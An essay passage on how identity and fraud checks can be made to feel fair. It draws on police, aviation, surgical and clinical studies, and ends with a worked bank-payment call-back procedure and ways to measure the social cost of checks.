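Hasisi and Weisburd were testing *procedural justice*, an idea from research on the police and courts. It holds that people judge an authority largely by whether its procedures seem fair, and accept unwelcome decisions more readily if they do. Researchers usually name four elements of a fair procedure: a chance to speak, neutrality, respect, and good reason to trust the official's motives.

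*A simple checklist, that is all it takes* (Langley, Ariel and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 65 teams of police officers who question travellers about terrorism at 21 ports in an unnamed European country. The researchers randomly assigned 34 teams to tick off a checklist of these ingredients during each interview, while the other 31 carried on as usual. With the checklist, 90% of the travellers who answered a survey said that the officer had introduced himself, compared with 47% without it. They rated the fairness of the interview 4.26 out of 5 with the checklist and 2.96 without it, and did not feel that the checklist made the interview longer.

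Most people in such interviews are probably innocent. Langley and colleagues cite British figures for 2011 and 2012, when officers examined 69,109 people at ports and detained 681, about one in a hundred.

The improvement is large enough to call for caution. Only 1,418 of the 10,225 travellers answered the survey, the officers handed out the invitations, and the researchers could not observe the interviews. Officers with the checklist may have been more eager than the others to get replies from contented travellers.

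An earlier trial in Australia found much smaller effects. Police in Queensland stop drivers at random to test their breath, and at 30 of 60 roadblocks, officers followed a longer script. According to CrimeSolutions' *Queensland Community Engagement Trial (QCET)*, they told drivers that the stops were random, explained their worry about drunk driving, asked for ideas on preventing crime, and thanked people at the end. Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues (2012), in *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police*, report that satisfaction rose by 0.18 standard deviations, so the average driver who heard the longer script was more satisfied than about 57% of those who did not.

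About 17% of the drivers who heard the longer script said the stop had changed their view of the police, compared with 12.5% of the others, but the answers don't show whether that view improved or worsened. The longer script also took more of the officers' time. Three hundred of these conversations filled a four-hour shift and exhausted them.

*Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters* (MacQueen and Bradford, 2015) reports a Scottish trial with the opposite result. The researchers gave road police a list of key messages and a leaflet for drivers. Drivers stopped by these officers trusted them less and were less satisfied with them than drivers stopped by other units, and their general trust in the police did not change. MacQueen and Bradford had not expected these results.

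Scottish police could not test breath at random, so drivers had more reason to wonder why an officer had chosen them, and many were visibly worried. Officers were already explaining themselves and putting people at ease, so the messages may have interrupted conversations that were going well. Only 6.6% of drivers returned the questionnaire. In their slides, *The Scottish Community Engagement Trial*, MacQueen and Bradford mention problems with police culture and the difficulty of separating a method from the organisation that uses it.

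A bank or an employer could give its staff the points to cover and let them choose the words, particularly if they are already good at this. The most useful point is probably that the check is needed because phone calls can be faked. "Voices are easy to copy now, so we ring everyone back" gives an honest person a reason that has nothing to do with her, whereas "I need to make sure you are who you say you are" invites her to wonder why she is doubted. Nobody seems to have compared such wordings in an identity check.

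The reason also has to be true and specific. In the University of Queensland's *The power of perception* (2019), Lorraine Mazerolle, who led the Queensland trial, gives the example of police mentioning a run of break-ins in the area. She adds that police have to work harder with minorities, who are already suspicious of them.

Courtesy doesn't make every check acceptable. In a survey of 1,970 passengers at Ben Gurion, fair and respectful treatment softened the effect of four extra screening measures, but two measures still made the checks feel hostile. *Closing the Gap*, which uses a survey of the same size at the same airport, reports that Israeli Muslims were less willing than other passengers to cooperate with security, but more willing after the researchers controlled for how fair and legitimate each passenger thought the process was.

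### Where checking a colleague is normal

When an air traffic controller gives an instruction, the pilot repeats it, and the controller listens for mistakes. The read-back tests whether the message came through correctly, so neither has reason to feel accused.

Cardosi (1994), in *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, examined recordings of 8,444 instructions from ten American control towers. Pilots made only 19 mistakes reading them back, and controllers missed seven of those. Call signs (the names of flights), the closest thing to an identity check, worked less well. In 81 cases the pilot replied with a different call sign from the one the controller had used, and the two cleared up fewer than half of these discrepancies.

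The recordings show that read-backs catch errors, but without a comparison group they can't show how many accidents read-backs prevent. Cardosi also did not ask how pilots or controllers felt about them. *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still calls the read-back a primary safeguard, but warns that it depends on human attention. It links that weakness to the 2024 runway collision at Tokyo's Haneda airport, which followed a misunderstood message about the order of departures.

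Such habits can also spread. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix compared recordings and found that pilots gave full read-backs 82% of the time in 2004, up from 60% in a 1996 study.

Surgical teams have a similar routine. Just before the first cut, they stop to introduce themselves and confirm the patient's identity, the operation and the place on the body, as *No signs of check-list fatigue* explains. The pause is part of a checklist the World Health Organization has recommended since 2008. *Professional teamwork and communication in the operating room* reports a study in eight countries that compared about 4,000 patients treated before the checklist was introduced with about as many treated after. Major complications fell from 11% to 7%, and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%. Other improvements over the same period could explain part of the fall, and not every later study has found a benefit.

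There is less evidence about how staff feel about being checked. *Surgical checklists* reports that the checklist improved staff attitudes to safety. In Denver, 92 of 180 surgical staff answered a survey for *Introducing standardized “readbacks” to improve patient safety in surgery*, and they overwhelmingly thought read-backs reduce errors. Neither finding shows whether a senior surgeon minds when a nurse asks him to confirm the patient's name.

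Staff skip routine checks when they are in a hurry. At a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, teams paused in only 67% of emergency operations and confirmed the patient's identity in 53%, according to *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*. A fraudster who invents an urgent payment is also relying on people to skip checks when they are rushed.

*CORESS feedback*, a paper on surgical errors, describes a clinician who injected local anaesthetic into the wrong side of a patient. Staff had sedated the patient before the final check, and he was awake but did not object. The clinician now sedates patients only after the check, and credited the rescue to a team in which everyone felt able to speak up. The comments on the case warn against "merely paying lip service" to checks.

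Families and companies could copy several features of these routines. Everybody learns the routine before they need it, which probably makes the checks much less hurtful. In Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer's game, too, people who expected control reacted less to it. The same rules apply to every rank, at least officially. And nobody has to take the blame for asking, because the profession requires it. The Amherst experiment with a neutral third person is consistent with this.

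Either side can also question the other. In Cardosi's recordings, pilots asked controllers to repeat themselves 78 times. There is less direct evidence that two-way identity checks ease resentment, and the Nigerian test of a company's authentication code was not encouraging. Two-way checks still have a practical advantage, because a customer who is used to asking for proof is harder to fool when a caller falsely claims to be from her bank.

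### When everyone has to take the test

Doctors who prescribe opioids sometimes test patients' urine to see whether they are taking the prescribed drug and nothing dangerous alongside it. If a doctor tests only the patients she suspects of misuse, she will offend them, and she may suspect the wrong ones. Some pain specialists therefore recommend testing every opioid patient, an approach called "universal precautions", after the term in infection control.

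Patients in addiction treatment who were interviewed for *Lived Experiences of Urine Drug Testing* found the tests supportive if they trusted their carers and punitive if they did not. One patient was pleased that a counsellor had waived the tests, saying in effect that the patient would have admitted any drug use. A rule that everyone must be tested would have prevented that gesture. Losing such gestures is the cost to expect from Burdin and colleagues' results, if people reward trust and do not punish control.

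The relationship with the doctor matters in a similar way to patients with chronic pain. In the Canadian interviews for *They think you’re trying to get the drug*, most of the trouble came from doctors who did not know the patient. One woman had done well on opioids for years under a doctor who knew her history. After she moved, new doctors saw that she was slim, tanned and strong and did not believe she was in pain.

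Patients can feel suspected even when a rule covers everyone who takes opioids. In *Opioid‐related policy changes*, people with chronic pain understood that a prescription monitoring programme was meant to protect them, but still felt like suspects. They mentioned the doctor's tone of voice, short sentences and lack of eye contact. The rule treats all opioid patients alike, but many people already look down on them as a group. A bank that asks every customer over 70 the same questions would have the same problem.

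These interviews suggest that a uniform rule is not enough to remove stigma. They can't show whether testing everyone makes patients safer, because they include no comparison between clinics that test everyone and clinics that don't.

Universal checks also burden everyone, which is a reason to reserve them for risky requests. They can burden some people more than others even when everyone follows the same steps. A grandfather with dementia, for example, will fail a code word check much more often than his granddaughter.

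### Failing without losing out

An honest person who fails a check needs another way to prove who she is, and the chance to explain her side is part of procedural justice. The other route has to be about as secure as the main one, or thieves will fail on purpose to reach it, as they can when a bank's voice check falls back on security questions. It should also require different abilities. Someone who can't remember a secret word may be able to visit a branch, and someone who can't travel may be able to rely on a relative she named in advance.

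An appeal must also be quick, unlike the one that took the Australian nursing student six months. A bank could promise that a person with the power to release a payment will answer within two hours, and give the customer a case number so that she doesn't have to prove everything again.

An organisation that demands a check will also design it more carefully if it has to compensate people for their time and for its mistakes. Suppose a bank had to pay £5 to each honest customer whose payment it held overnight, and saved £2,000 for each fraud it stopped. If it held 1,000 payments and 20 were frauds, it would pay £4,900 in compensation and save £40,000, so it would keep holding payments. If only one were a fraud, it would pay £4,995 to save £2,000, and would have a reason to choose more carefully which payments to hold. The bank would break even at about one fraud in 400 held payments.

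The British refund rule gives banks a reason to stop fraud, but no similar reason to avoid delaying honest people. Some customers might make odd-looking payments to collect the £5 compensation, so the bank could limit how often it pays the same person.

### A clerk, a director and £48,000

At 4:40 on a Friday afternoon, a finance clerk gets an email from a director. He wants £48,000 sent to a new account that day, and says the deal is confidential and he is about to board a plane. Her company's rule is to "check anything suspicious", so to follow it she has to decide that her director looks suspicious, ring him, and more or less tell him so. If she is wrong, she has insulted a superior and perhaps lost him a deal.

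A better procedure might work as follows. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. The rule covers every payment to a new account and every change to an existing payee's details, whoever asks, including the chief executive. Secret and urgent deals are not exempt.
2. The finance director announces the rule to all managers before anyone has to use it, and goes through the first call-back herself. Managers put two phone numbers in the company directory. To change a number, they need the approval of two people, and somebody rings the old number to confirm.
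3. The clerk replies to the email with a standard message: "Thank you, I have this. We ring back about every new account, so I'm calling your directory number now." She ignores any number in the email.
4. On the phone she says: "It's Leah in accounts. Emails and voices are easy to fake, so we do this with everyone. If you'd like to check that it's me, ring back through the switchboard."
5. She asks the director to tell her the payee, the amount and the last four digits of the account. She does not read them out first, because a man hurrying to his gate will say yes to almost anything. She compares his answers with the written request and then reads them back to him, which also catches typing errors.
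6. For payments over £10,000, a colleague looks at the request and the record of the call before releasing the money.

The fallback matters most here because the director is on a plane. If nobody answers at either number, the clerk rings a deputy whom the company has named in advance and allowed to know about confidential deals. The deputy must have learned of the deal from another source, since someone who has only read the same email can't confirm the payment. If nobody can confirm it before the bank's deadline, the payment waits until Monday, and the clerk writes, "I couldn't reach anyone who can confirm this, so the payment will go on Monday once someone does. This is our usual rule, and we take responsibility for the delay."

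A director who objects can ring the duty finance manager, who must answer within half an hour. The manager can help find somebody who knows about the deal but can't waive the check. The company states in writing that no clerk will suffer for holding a payment, and it doesn't count call-backs against clerks' targets.

If the email is fake, the thief will probably reply that he can't take calls and offer another number. Under the rule, the clerk doesn't have to judge whether this is plausible.

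Suppose the company makes 600 such calls a year at ten minutes each, and a clerk's time costs £30 an hour. The calls then cost £3,000 a year. If 3% of genuine payments have to wait and each delay costs £200, that adds £3,600. The rule pays for itself if it prevents one £48,000 theft about every seven years. Even if each call annoyed the person at the other end as much as losing £5, preventing one theft every five years would be enough.

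### Measuring the social cost

Before an organisation can say that a check is acceptable, it has to compare people who go through the check with similar people who don't. For harmless requests, such as ordering a statement, a bank could skip the questions for a randomly chosen half of customers. Leaving large payments unchecked would be reckless, so for those the bank can compare two versions of the check, or introduce it in some branches months before others. Langley and colleagues assigned whole teams rather than individual officers, because officers who work together copy each other. Call-centre staff do too, so a bank would also need to assign them by team.

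| What to measure | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time | From the first question until the request is complete, including queues and repeat calls | A low average can include a few people who lost days |
| Abandonment | Follow everyone who starts, and ring a sample of those who stop | Some of those who give up are thieves |
| False rejections | Find out who later proved to be genuine, by age, sex, ethnicity, disability and language | Honest people who never come back look like thieves |
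| Feeling respected | Put the same short questions to both groups | Those who reply may differ from those who don't |

A company needs data on many people to tell whether a check wrongly rejects one group more often than another. If a check refuses 4% of honest people in one group and 2% in another, the company needs about 1,140 honest people from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Finding that many people in a small minority may take years or require several companies to pool their figures.

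The survey can use existing questions about respect. Mazerolle and colleagues asked drivers whether the officer had treated them with dignity, listened, and been fair in deciding to stop them. Hasisi and Weisburd asked whether people felt humiliated, intimidated or treated differently from others. People who skipped the check can't answer most of these, so the survey also needs questions everyone can answer, such as whether they think the bank trusts them.

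Low response rates are the main danger, as the police trials show. Suppose 20% of the people checked felt insulted, but only 7% of them returned the form, compared with 14% of everyone else. Only 11% of respondents would say they felt insulted. One short question at the end of every call would reach more people, as long as the agent who asked the security questions doesn't also ask that one.

A company could estimate the hurt, *s* in the break-even rule, in money. It could offer customers a small discount for answering three questions on a harmless request, and vary the discount at random. If customers want 40p on average and the half-minute this takes is worth 10p to them, the annoyance of being asked accounts for about 30p. Some customers may choose to answer without a discount because they like the protection, and for them the figure would be negative.
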